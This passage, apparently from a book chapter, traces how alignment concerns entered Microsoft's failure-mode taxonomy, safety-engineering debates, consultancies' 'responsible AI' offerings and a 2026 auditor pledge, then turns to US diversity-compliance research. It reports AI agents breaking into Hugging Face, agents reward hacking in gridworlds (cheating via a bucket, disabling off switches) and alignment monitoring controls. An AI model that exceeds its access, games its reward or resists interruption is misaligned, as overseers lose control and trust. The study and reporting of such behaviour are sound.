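Microsoft's list also includes buffer overflows, but as flaws that a human attacker exploits. Siva Kumar and colleagues divided failures by whether a person meant to cause them, so they classed reward hacking as an accident. This division was sensible in 2019, when most systems that hacked their rewards were playing games. It works badly for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an attack carried out by OpenAI agents.

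### From the list to the security review

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted "tangible engineering outcomes" and reported that Microsoft had used the list to change its Security Development Lifecycle, the procedure its engineers follow to build secure software. The claim was important because the procedure had changed Microsoft's work before. In 2002, after a computer worm exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's code, the company stopped writing new software for two months to fix known security flaws. The lifecycle grew out of that effort. Reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, according to Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

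The lifecycle includes threat modelling, in which engineers work out what an attacker could do to a product and how to prevent it. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is the guidance for machine learning. It contains questions for a security review, such as how a team would know if someone had tampered with its data, and covers each of the eleven attacks. It calls Microsoft's list an "Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Taxonomy" and omits all six unintentional failures. Siva Kumar was one of its four authors, so they knew about the unintentional failures.

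Some of the review questions could still help a team catch an accident. One is how the team would notice wrong outputs that triggered no error report, and another is whether the product uses reinforcement learning on unchecked public content, but neither mentions a badly chosen reward.

Microsoft's incident responders use a "bug bar", a table that rates vulnerabilities so that the worst get attention first. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) write that its machine learning supplement "focuses entirely on intentional/malicious behaviors". That limit is reasonable for a security team, whose job is to stop attackers, but Siva Kumar and colleagues offered no matching procedure for accidents. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) recommends the full list to engineers and policymakers, the threat-modelling guidance to developers and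 the bug bar to incident responders. Reward hacking therefore appeared only in the list, which people read for background, and not in the two documents they worked through.

A threat-modelling specialist who reviewed the documents in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) liked that they put attacks and accidents in one framework, but was surprised to find so little about bias. Of the eight questions about harm to customers, three concerned trolling or bad publicity. The reviewer traced this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public and was corrupted by trolls. Microsoft's own embarrassments seem to have shaped its review questions more than the research literature did.

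### Looking for evidence of use

The list spread outside Microsoft within weeks. On 11 December, Dulaunoy (2019), in *new*, added it to MISP, an open-source platform where security teams share information about threats. *MISP taxonomy format* (Dulaunoy and Iklody, 2025) explains that MISP's taxonomies are sets of labels for classifying security events. The taxonomy made from Microsoft's list includes all six unintentional failures, so an analyst can label an incident "12-reward-hacking". The copying was hasty, with two entries numbered 10 and one attack's description repeated under the next.

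Policy writers picked up the terms too. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites Microsoft's list and names reward hacking, side effects, distributional shifts and natural adversarial examples as unintentional failures. It adds objectives that fail to capture people's values, a problem Microsoft left out.

None of these documents describes an engineer who changed a design, delayed a release or opened an incident because of the entries on reward hacking, side effects or distributional shift. A label in MISP can be used to record such an incident, but its existence does not show that anyone has done so. The public evidence shows that Microsoft adopted the alignment terms, but not that it made them part of its procedures. Microsoft's product reviews are private, so its engineers may have used the entries without saying so.

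Even the half of the list about attacks had little effect at first. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations about attacks, but not about reward hacking or distributional shifts. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 had no suitable tools for protecting their machine learning systems. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Organisations that saw deliberate attacks this way were unlikely to be checking for reward hacking.

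### What safety engineers made of it

Safety engineering is much older than alignment research. Its practitioners decide what a whole system must never do, then gather evidence that it will not do it, using tests, analysis and expert knowledge. "Failure mode" is one of their terms. In failure modes and effects analysis, which Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes as a bottom-up method, engineers ask how each component could fail and trace the consequences for the rest of the system.

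Microsoft's list includes failure modes but not their effects. Suppose a driverless car doesn't stop at a junction. An attacker may have trained its classifier to misread signs that carry a certain sticker, the classifier may have misread an ordinary sign, or the sign may be lying on the ground. Microsoft lists these as three separate entries, one under attacks and two under accidents. A safety engineer would start from the danger they share, a car crossing the junction at speed, and might make the car slow down at every junction on its map. Gilmer and colleagues had recommended much the same, writing that no sign detector is perfect, so a car's designers have to build controls that cope with the detector's errors.

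In December 2019, members of a mailing list for safety engineers discussed Microsoft's document. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, objected that it mixed failures of a component with failures in the process of developing it. Incomplete testing, for example, is a mistake made by the development team, and it could lead to any of the other five failures. Jones (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, was unimpressed by the whole subject because learned models are programs, and programs go wrong.

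Hunter (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, thought it too early to dismiss these failures in that way. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, a systematic failure has a definite cause that engineers can remove by changing the design. For a learning system, that cause might lie in the data or the training, and a system that keeps learning after release can keep developing new faults. Hunter recommended Krakovna's collection of AI safety resources, and added that there was no need yet to call Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films.

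Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, replied that people in "AI safety" did not use "safety" as the standards do, to mean freedom from unacceptable risk, and sometimes confused it with reliability. A system can have one without the other. A lift that halts whenever a sensor fails is unreliable but may be quite safe, and a car that reliably obeys an order to speed through a village is dangerous. As an example of good practice, Ladkin cited California's regulator, which quickly took Uber's driverless cars off the state's roads when the company ignored its permit rules. Uber then moved its tests to Arizona.

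Francis Rhys Ward worked in a safety engineering programme at York before starting research on how AI can learn human values. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) describes two groups that both call their work AI safety. Safety engineers set requirements for current and near-term systems, then test and verify them with regulation in mind. The other group, which Ward calls longtermist, studies the goals of machines that might become smarter than people. Ward wanted the groups to learn from each other and thought DeepMind's three headings were a step towards that.

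Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote Microsoft's list mainly for computer security professionals, who look for attackers, although its title comes from safety engineering and half of its accidents come from alignment research. A company with hundreds of products cannot analyse the hazards of all of them in one document, so the shared vocabulary that the list provides is a reasonable place to start.

### Later lists for AI agents

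Microsoft has since moved closer to the engineers' method. For its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the company's red team, which tests Microsoft's AI by attacking it, carried out a failure modes and effects analysis of current and expected designs for AI agents. The team found new safety and security failures, especially where several agents work together. After a year of further tests, Microsoft updated the results in June 2026 in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*.

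Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) traces this work back to the 2019 list. In 2020 Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations turned the list's security failures into a public catalogue, now called MITRE ATLAS. The project did not cover the accidents. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced that the company was extending its severity ratings to new kinds of AI vulnerability. Microsoft's description of its development lifecycle for AI (2026) warns that older threat models miss data poisoning, malicious tools and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. For applications that handle sensitive data, Microsoft still refers developers to the 2019 threat-modelling guidance, which lists eleven attacks.

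## Faculty, PwC and the sale of responsible AI

Microsoft published its list of failures for free, but consultants had to turn similar worries into services that a bank or a hospital would pay for. They mostly sold these services as "responsible AI", a corporate label for work on fairness, explainability, robustness, privacy and governance. The London consultancy Faculty had taken its interest in safety directly from the movement, so its publications show fairly clearly what it kept and what it left out when it looked for customers.

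### From Overcoming Bias to four headings

Faculty, founded in 2014, builds AI systems for other organisations. *Safety from the start* (2019), a first-person post on its website, describes how the writer came across the blog Overcoming Bias while doing a doctorate in quantum physics. Yudkowsky, who wrote for the blog, claimed that powerful AI threatened humanity more than global warming or pandemics. The writer was slow to dismiss this because Yudkowsky seemed to understand the foundations of quantum mechanics better than the writer did. More than ten years later, the writer concluded that "the weirdos got something right", though they had been wrong about other things.

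The writer saw no chance that the techniques of 2019 would become superintelligent without further development, and compared training a model to firing clay in a kiln, because training fixed the model's ability to do one task. (The comparison was out of date within three years, by which time OpenAI's customers were using a single model, InstructGPT, for many different tasks.) But the writer also argued for starting work early, since nobody would wait until the last year to deal with an asteroid due to hit the Earth in a few decades.

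The writer also raised a good objection to this analogy. People know how asteroids move, but not what technology a superintelligence would use. Someone who tried to make cars safe before they were invented might have designed horseshoes with a better grip. The writer replied that nobody will know the right technology until a superintelligence exists, when it will be too late, and that tools for explainability and robustness should carry over to much more complex systems. That last claim matters because it allowed Faculty to count work for present-day clients as preparation for superintelligence. The writer mentioned "very good reasons" to believe it but did not give them.

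Faculty had planned to start with short-term and medium-term problems and work up to long-term ones. It expected safety work to take about five years to earn any money, which it would then spend on more research, but found that near-term safety was immediately useful in ordinary projects. By October 2019 it had divided the subject into four parts: fairness ("doing the right thing"), robustness (continuing to do it in the complicated real world), privacy, and explainability.

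The sales argument based on this division was that clients who wanted the best-performing model needed explainability and robustness, and those concerned about "not getting sued" needed fairness and privacy. Faculty invited anyone interested in "responsible and ethical AI, or legal and performant AI" to get in touch.

All four are worth having, but a system can have them and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a lender wants a healthy business and trains a model to bring in as much fee income as possible. The model learns to favour borrowers who will pay late. It could still treat men and women alike, work equally well on next year's applicants, reveal nobody's data and give a clear reason for every decision. An explanation might help an alert manager notice the problem, but the fault is in the objective. DeepMind's researchers put such faults under the heading "specification", but Faculty's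 scheme had no heading for them unless "doing the right thing" means much more than fairness.

### Stuart Russell's appointment

On 7 November 2019, Faculty (2019) announced that Stuart Russell would advise the company on AI safety. Russell had just published a book on the subject, *Human Compatible*. In Faculty's statement, he said that algorithms were making more and more decisions about people's finances, jobs, health and social security, and that few data scientists could be certain that theirs were safe. He wanted to help Faculty ensure that the algorithms its clients used were "fair, explainable, and robust".

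Five years earlier, Russell had written of "species-ending problems" and explained how a capable system can push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme. Neither point is in the statement. Russell had not changed his mind, since he had always used household robots and self-driving cars as examples too, and extinction is an unusual subject for a client announcement. But a manager who learned about AI safety from the announcement would have taken it to mean three desirable properties of a credit-scoring model.

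In the announcement, Faculty defined robustness as algorithms "working the way they were intended", which is close to the looser meaning of alignment. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, said the firm's work would help organisations to use AI in a way that was "accountable and explainable as well as profitable".

Faculty also wrote that its safety work extended to "further-reaching concerns about AI's future development", and listed four recent papers. One dealt with problems taken directly from the alignment movement.

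### Raising an agent

In *Parenting* (2019), Frye and Feige, who both worked at Faculty, described a way of training agents that they compared loosely to raising a child. They tested the method in DeepMind's gridworlds on five problems: dangerous exploration, reward hacking, side effects, agents that avoid interruption, and agents that misbehave when their supervisor is away.

Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar surroundings. It offers its "parent" two moves, and the parent picks one, calls them equal or rejects both. The chance that the agent asks is pᶠ, where f is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings and p is a setting between 0 and 1. If p is 0.5, the agent always asks the first time, but the chance falls to 50% after one question and 25% after two. If p is 0.99, the chance is still about 90% after ten questions.

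In more familiar places, the agent records short clips of its behaviour, and the parent compares them in pairs. Christiano and colleagues had used such comparisons to train a reward model, but Frye and Feige used them to train the agent directly to choose the moves the parent preferred.

They measured how many times an agent drowned while learning to cross an island, averaged over 1,000 runs of each method.

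| Training method | Drownings before the agent learned the best route | Questions to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | About 2,300 | None |
| Comparing clips, without asking for help | 47 | 51 |
| Asking for help, p = 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| Asking for help, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 |

The most cautious agent took up no more of the parent's attention than the agent that never asked for help, but it asked its questions before acting instead of afterwards.

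Frye and Feige avoided a reward model partly because people's comparisons do not determine one completely. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for reaching a goal and subtracts 1 for pushing a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. A five-step route that traps the box scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a seven-step route that doesn't scores 1, so the agent takes the longer route. But because the clips that people compare are all the same length, a second reward model that also subtracts 1 for every step would fit their choices equally well. Under that model the shorter route scores 0 − 5 = −5 and the longer one 1 − 7 = −6, so the agent traps the box. Engineers can correct for this by trial and error, but they have to repeat the process for every new task.

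An agent that only copies its parent's preferences might never outperform the parent, so Frye and Feige lengthened the clips as training went on. Longer clips let the parent see the benefits of moves it would not have thought of. In the tomato-watering world, the parent's own plan watered about two plants per episode. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning watered more than five, but only after the researchers removed the bucket that lets agents cheat. The parented agent came close to that level with the bucket still there.

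No human took part in the experiments. The parent was a program that always gave the right answer, as Frye and Feige acknowledged, and some of the results follow almost entirely from that assumption. After 50 questions, for example, the agent never disabled its off switch in 100 trials, because the parent would never approve of a clip in which it did. The drowning figures are more informative because they show how much help the agent needed. Frye and Feige also limited their claims to settings where people already understand the dangers, whereas the movement was most worried about systems that find strategies nobody has foreseen.

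Even so, the paper is original alignment research from a company that earned its income from consultancy. Its acknowledgements thank Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the movement's early donors. In October 2019 Faculty was saying that sales drove its safety research, but Tallinn had paid for this project, its clearest piece of alignment research.

### Drones, government tests and Accenture

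Faculty resold AI models of the kind OpenAI makes and advised government and industry on their use, but did not develop such models itself, according to Jolly (2025) in the *Guardian* article *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*. A defence industry company that worked with Faculty said Faculty also had experience of putting AI models on drones.

Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* adds that Faculty had carried out tests for the British government's AI Safety Institute since 2023, and that its government contracts were worth at least £26.6 million in total. Faculty was therefore being paid for safety work, though by a government body set up for that purpose. Its partner in the drone work, the start-up Hadean, described joint projects on identifying subjects and tracking moving objects.

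A Faculty executive told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that many readers of the *Guardian* story had "treated it as an advert". Fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability mostly concern how well a system does its job. A drone that reliably tracks whatever its operator selects would do well on most of them, so the four headings did little to help Faculty decide which jobs to accept.

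In January 2026 the consulting company Accenture agreed to buy Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) presented the purchase as part of Accenture's effort to recast itself as a leader in AI. Accenture (2026) announced on 16 March that it had completed the deal but did not disclose the terms. More than 400 Faculty staff joined a company of about 784,000 people.

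Accenture still lists AI safety among Faculty's services, between strategy and the building of AI systems. Its announcement uses "safe" mainly to describe how clients will adopt AI, and does not mention superintelligence or Faculty's research lab. Warner, who became Accenture's chief technology officer, said that the next few years would be "hugely consequential for the world", then spoke about how hard companies would find it to adapt. The deal put a co-founder of a company with an early safety research group in charge of technology at one of the world's largest consultancies, but the announcement does not describe what Warner intends to do about alignment there.

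### PwC's toolkit and Deloitte's quality mark

The large accounting and consulting firms came to the subject without Faculty's history. PwC launched a Responsible AI Toolkit at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China, in July 2019. The toolkit offered clients frameworks, assessments and some software, including a quick way to check a model's outputs against different definitions of bias. PwC's *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* divides the subject into five "dimensions": governance; ethics and regulation; interpretability and explainability; robustness and security; and bias and fairness.

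The guide uses the word "align" in the ordinary business sense. One question PwC wanted a company's managers to be able to answer was "How does AI align with the business strategy?" The question is about whether an investment suits the company's plans, and a manager could answer it fully without knowing whether the model pursues what its designers intended.

PwC discussed safety under robustness and security. It wrote that AI systems must "above all" be safe for the people they affect, and gave healthcare and driverless cars as examples. The most specific danger it described was an attacker altering a stop sign so that a car reads it as a speed limit, a danger also studied in the security research behind Microsoft's list. PwC mentioned "mass annihilation by autonomous weapons" at the end of a list of society's concerns, but did not address it under any of the five dimensions.

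PwC predicted that the next generation of AI systems would be increasingly "self-aware", meaning able to detect and correct their own faults and unethical decisions. It presented this as a gain in resilience, apparently without noticing how close it had come to the alignment movement's subject. An alignment researcher would ask what a system with the wrong objective would count as a fault.

PwC pitched the toolkit to engineers as well as executives. *A practical guide to responsible AI* (Rao, 2019) advertised a PwC-funded session at a technical conference in September 2019. It listed safety last, after bias, interpretability, robustness and security, and promised case studies about explaining a model's decisions. Rao led PwC's work on AI and had published research on intelligent agents, so unfamiliarity with the field does not explain what the session left out.

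About 250 executives completed PwC's survey in May and June 2019. PwC's *Leaders Need to Take Responsibility for, and Action on, Responsible AI Practices* (2019) reports that only 20% had clearly defined processes for identifying the risks of AI, while over 60% relied on their developers or on informal processes, or had no documented procedure. If their AI did something wrong, 56% would find it hard to explain why.

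Another of PwC's questions was closer to alignment. Of the respondents whose organisations used AI at scale, 39% were only "somewhat" sure that they knew how to stop it if it went wrong. Soares and Fallenstein had also worried about shutdown, but they were asking whether the machine would have a motive to interfere with it.

The survey was also a sales tool. The respondents had filled in a diagnostic questionnaire that came with the toolkit, PwC offered the same questionnaire free to other companies, and the guide ends with "PwC can help." The figures probably fairly reflect the disorder among companies interested enough to answer, but those companies are not a representative sample of businesses in general.

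The Dutch branch of Deloitte, another large accounting firm, joined the Foundation for Responsible Robotics to offer a quality mark for AI and robots, according to Consultancy.eu's *Deloitte launches certified quality mark for AI and Robotics* (2018). Deloitte hoped to use the mark across Europe and later worldwide. The report gives bias as the main reason for the mark and cites a recruitment program that Amazon dropped because it discriminated against women. It mentions a machine takeover only as a tempting distraction, comparing it to Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films. Noel Sharkey of the foundation wanted to "counter the scare stories, and the hype" before they provoked a public backlash.

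Unlike an adviser, a certifier can refuse to certify a product. But Deloitte also planned to help the businesses it assessed improve, and a certifier that does both has some reason to let its own clients pass. The report on Deloitte's mark contains nothing about alignment. PwC used the word "safety" and included a question about shutdown, but only Faculty had done research on why a machine might pursue the wrong goal.

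### The people who own ethics

Other people inside technology companies were trying to turn outside criticism into everyday procedure. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) call them "ethics owners", from the corporate habit of saying that someone "owns" a project. The researchers drew on their fieldwork at industry meetings and workshops, and on interviews with 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. Fifteen of the interviewees had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs, and the other two were outspoken employees who managed no one.

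They found that three beliefs, which they call logics, shaped what the ethics owners could do. Campaigners might ask a company to stop selling face recognition to the police because it misidentifies Black people more often than white people.

Meritocracy is the belief that people succeed in technology because they are the most able, and that their ability carries over to other subjects. A company that thinks this way will ask its own engineers whether a harm is realistic, and perhaps give them a code of ethics or a training course. It will give less weight to campaigners' experience and to the views of politicians who get a technical detail wrong. If one of its systems later harms someone, the company can blame an engineer's judgement.

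Under technological solutionism, a company treats the same complaint as a fault in its product. A senior management consultant told the researchers that a company would have no trouble with its AI if its data was good and it had checked for bias. The face recognition company might collect more photographs of Black people until the error rates matched. This would be an improvement, but the campaigners had asked whether the police should have the system at all. In Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), a report on a talk about the study, Moss observes that many of the hardest social problems come from products that "work exactly as intended".

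Under market fundamentalism, the decision depends on customers and competitors. On this view, the company should withdraw its product if lawsuits or lost sales would cost more than the police contracts bring in. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot, and an executive worried about falling behind if rivals did not follow the same rules.

Faculty's case closely resembles what Metcalf and colleagues described, though they did not study Faculty or alignment. Faculty was first worried about systems people might build in the future, but it ended up selling tools that improved the systems its clients were already building, partly as protection against lawsuits.

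The researchers also describe how ethical procedures can backfire. They compare this to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers and managers followed NASA's risk procedures carefully and gradually got used to warning signs. NASA at least had a clear list of losses it would not tolerate, which technology companies lack. A finished checklist can then give people the impression that ethics "has been done". One engineer told the researchers that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

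These interviews are good evidence of how the work feels to the people who do it. The study does not count how many interviewees held each view or measure whether any product became less harmful. It may also miss successes. Companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, so an ethics owner's best work may be invisible to outsiders. Metcalf also had a professional interest in the subject, as a co-founder of the consultancy Ethical Resolve.

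### The case for a version that sells

The interviews also contain a good defence of the consultants. A senior leader in a research division said that staff will ignore any process that gets in their way and adds no value "because they don't have to". If that is right, companies will not use a stricter version of AI safety that brings them no benefit, and without PwC's five dimensions they would often have used nothing. Most of PwC's respondents had no formal process for spotting risks, and few of their managers would have read a paper on decision theory. PwC had more than 250,000 staff in 158 countries and was already selling advice to such companies.

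Scale also helps small firms. Some of the ethics owners thought these firms could not afford to develop their own ethical practices but could adopt tools that somebody else had paid for. A fairness check benefits a job applicant whom a biased program would have rejected, even if the employer bought the check only to avoid a lawsuit.

Translating an outside demand into company practice need not remove the power to refuse, either. One ethics owner at a company that sells software to other businesses had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out problematic clients. A sales department can follow such a guideline, and doing so can cost the company money.

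The defence is much stronger for fairness than for alignment. A bank already has a legal reason to care about discrimination, so a consultant can sell it a test for bias. In 2019 almost no client had a system that could deceive its operators or resist correction, so it was reasonable for consultants to leave out protection that clients did not need. But nothing in a service built around clients' existing worries would lead consultants to add that protection when the systems changed, unless clients started asking for it or someone else insisted.

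Consultants are also badly placed to pass on the movement's least welcome advice, that some systems should be delayed, because clients who hire them to install an AI system want it installed. Neither Faculty's post nor PwC's guide suggests that a client might do better to abandon a project, though individual consultants may well have said so in private.

### Outside auditors for six AI companies

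On 3 December 2026, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that each company promised to set up its own safety team and to bring in an outside auditor by 31 December.

By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will introduce internal controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways". Here "alignment" refers to what a model does, not to a company's business strategy. Such controls would address behaviour like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Faculty, PwC and Deloitte did not describe that danger to clients in their 2018 and 2019 offerings.

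According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review whether the company has kept its promises. The four commitments come from an accord the companies signed in September, which had no deadlines.

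The companies will choose their own auditors, as a consultancy's clients choose their advisers, so an auditor who reports unwelcome findings risks losing the work. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December.

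## Civil rights law and diversity management in American firms

The AI companies that made pledges in December 2026 still had to work out what good internal controls would be. American employers had faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when a new law banned discrimination without specifying how to comply. Sociologists have since measured which of the employers' measures had any effect.

### A ban without instructions

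In 1961 President Kennedy ordered companies with federal contracts to take "affirmative action" to end discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 extended the ban on discrimination to private employers generally. Neither specified what employers had to do. Congress also chose not to create an agency with the power to set standards, so judges across the country decided what the law required, one case at a time.

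*Inventing Equal Opportunity* (Dobbin, 2009) argues that personnel managers filled this gap. Civil rights groups ran job banks and advised employers on recruitment for a few years, but they had little influence on companies by the end of the 1960s. Personnel staff at Lockheed's Georgia aircraft factory were the first to propose changes, soon after the company won a billion-dollar air force contract. About 300 employers joined a group that promised to drop rules barring Black people, Latinos and women from certain jobs.

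Legal pressure on firms grew in the 1970s. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, which had excluded Black applicants by testing them for skills the job did not need. The Court did not require proof that the company had meant to discriminate. By the end of the decade, workers were filing more than 5,000 civil rights suits a year, up from several hundred.

Personnel managers had long favoured written job descriptions, performance evaluations and the advertising of every vacancy, and they responded to civil rights law by recommending all three as protection against bias. They also adapted the grievance procedures in union contracts to handle complaints of discrimination. Lawyers did not want to recommend remedies that no court had approved. By the end of the century the personnel profession had grown tenfold, while the workforce had only doubled.

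Judges then looked to leading companies to decide what counted as a good effort. In 1998 the Supreme Court encouraged employers to adopt sexual harassment grievance procedures, which 95% of them already had. Hardly anyone had checked whether such procedures reduced discrimination or harassment.

Dobbin's comparison with France suggests that the law's vagueness mattered less than its unpredictability. French courts did not reinterpret discrimination law broadly, so French companies had no reason to guess how it might change, and they did very little. American companies kept adding procedures because any of them might help in court.

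Advisers had a reason to exaggerate the threat of lawsuits, since they stood to sell more protection against it. *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity* (Edelman, 2004) reports that personnel journals repeatedly gave half a million dollars as a typical jury award for unfair dismissal. When Edelman and two colleagues checked the verdicts in the two states most favourable to employees, the median award was $93,750 in California and $100,000 in Michigan.

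### From civil rights to diversity

The Reagan administration cut back civil rights enforcement in the early 1980s, which threatened the specialists whom companies had hired to help them avoid lawsuits. Kelly and Dobbin, in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, describe how these specialists stopped presenting their work as legal compliance and began presenting it as good management. They argued that a company wastes talent when its managers favour people of their own race and sex. "Equal opportunity" programmes became "diversity management" programmes, often with much the same content.

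*Workforce 2000*, a consulting firm's 1987 report, predicted that most American workers would be non-white by 2005 and that companies would need different skills to manage them. The prediction rested on a faulty assumption, but it gave consultants a new argument to rally around.

In *Diversity Rhetoric and the Managerialization of Law* (2001), Lauren Edelman, Sally Riggs Fuller and Iona Mara-Drita analyzed the content of professional management writing from the 1980s and 1990s. By the early 1990s, articles on "diversity" had largely replaced articles on "civil rights" and "affirmative action". Early articles focused on categories protected by law, such as race, sex and national origin. Later ones added differences in lifestyle, region, communication style, dress and even taste in food. Many writers credited diversity with creativity and profit, and contrasted it with the law, which they described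 as a source of inefficient rules.

Edelman and colleagues call it managerialization when managers' own concerns, such as efficiency and smooth working relations, change what a law means inside a company.

It affects individual complaints as well as journal articles. In earlier research, Edelman and others found that the staff who handle discrimination complaints tend to treat them as personality clashes or poor management. Suppose a Black employee complains that a supervisor promotes only white colleagues. The complaint handler might arrange counselling for the two of them or move the employee to another department. The employee may be satisfied, but nobody has asked whether the promotions were lawful.

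It is harder to establish whether the wider meaning of diversity did any harm. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Definition of Diversity Expands, Hiring of Racial Minorities Stalls* reports on a study by Modupe Akinola and colleagues, who compared the diversity statements and staff of about 3,000 law offices between 2010 and 2019. About 83% of the offices added categories that the law does not protect, such as personality or perspective. Offices that listed more of these categories tended to have a smaller share of racial minorities, but there was no such pattern for women. This is only a correlation. The researchers suggest that attention may have drifted away from race, but they also consider that firms may have widened the definition because they were failing to hire minorities and wanted a target they could meet.

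An experiment can separate the effect of a policy's wording from the firm's motives. In *The Social Psychology of Inclusion*, Williams gave people different reasons for valuing diversity and then had them choose a job candidate. Those who read the "business case", which emphasises profit and performance, were less likely to pick a Black candidate than those who read about civil rights law. The result suggests that the reason a company gives for a policy can affect how its managers carry it out, although choosing a candidate in an experiment is not the same as hiring one.

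Plitmann, in *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?*, objects that researchers such as Edelman blame companies for a weakness in the law itself. In the 1978 *Bakke* case, Justice Lewis Powell held that universities could not consider race in admissions to make up for discrimination in society, but could consider it as one factor among many in seeking a diverse student body. Plitmann therefore argues that a company that counts foreign travel or a taste for unusual food as diversity has understood the legal idea quite well.

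The objection is strongest for universities, since the Supreme Court never directly addressed this argument for diversity in employment cases. But it is a reason not to assume that companies are always the ones who dilute a movement's ideas. The alignment movement's 2015 open letter left out extinction before any company had adopted its language.

### Which measures changed who became a manager

In 2002 most large American workplaces had at least one programme meant to help women and minorities advance, but there was little evidence about which programmes worked. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined this question using data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. It combined the annual counts of staff by race, sex and type of job that employers above a certain size must send the government with interviews with a manager at each workplace about which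 programmes it had used and when.

They compared each workplace before and after it adopted a programme, so a lasting preference for diversity at some workplaces could not explain the results. They also controlled for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year and for factors such as size, lawsuits and the local supply of workers.

The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. The odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it.

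| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan, with yearly goals | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
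| Mentoring programmes | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

The first three measures, which make a particular person or group responsible for progress, had the broadest benefits. Training and ratings, which try to change how individual managers think, did little or backfired. Mentoring helped Black women a good deal but had no clear effect on the other two groups.

Kalev and colleagues explain the pattern by decoupling, the separation of formal policy from actual practice. A university department, for example, may advertise every post openly while its head still asks friends for names. If everybody is responsible for equal opportunity, managers with production targets to meet will tend to neglect it. A committee that reviews the figures every year makes it harder for them to do so.

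By 2002, 63% of the workplaces had an affirmative action plan, which federal contractors had to write. Diversity training, one of the least effective measures, was the next most common, at 39%. Only 19% had a diversity committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff. A committee required no extra employees or expensive consultants.

Even the best measures had small effects in absolute terms. Where employers set up a diversity committee, Black women's share of management rose from about 1.4% to 1.8%. The average workplace in the study had roughly 90 managers, so this amounts to about one more Black woman in management for every three workplaces. Over the whole period, white men's share of management fell from 81% to 61%, while white women's rose from 16% to 26%, Black women's from 0.4% to 2%, and Black men's from 1% to 3.1%.

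The study has other limits. The government's category of "managers" covers every level of management, so the figures cannot show whether anyone became an executive. Employers also chose when to start a programme, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the arrival of a more determined chief executive. Kalev and colleagues checked for this by looking for signs of change two and three years before each programme began, and by repeating the analysis with only the workplaces that eventually adopted it. The results held up, which makes a hidden cause less likely but does not rule one out.

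An earlier study by Edelman and Petterson followed a national sample of organisations from 1984 to 1989 and found that neither equal opportunity offices nor affirmative action plans directly increased the share of women or minorities in the workforce. Organisations with such offices were more likely to start special recruitment programmes, which did raise the share of minorities. Kalev and colleagues also found gains from targeted recruitment. Edelman has suggested that low enthusiasm for civil rights in the late 1980s affected the earlier results, but Kalev and colleagues found no sign that programmes worked better in one period than another. Edelman and Petterson also measured the whole workforce, while Kalev and colleagues measured management. Their findings differ on whether putting someone in charge helps by itself, since Kalev and colleagues still found gains from diversity staff after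 accounting for recruitment programmes and formal rules for hiring and promotion.

### Inspectors and lawsuits

Kalev and colleagues also tested the effects of outside pressure. Winning a federal contract, which required a firm to practise affirmative action, did not by itself increase the share of women or Black people in management. After a compliance review, in which federal officials examined how a contractor treated its staff, the odds of being in management rose by about 8% for both white women and Black men. Only about a third of the contractors had ever been reviewed. After a discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose by about 15% for white women and by 3% to 5% for Black men and Black women.

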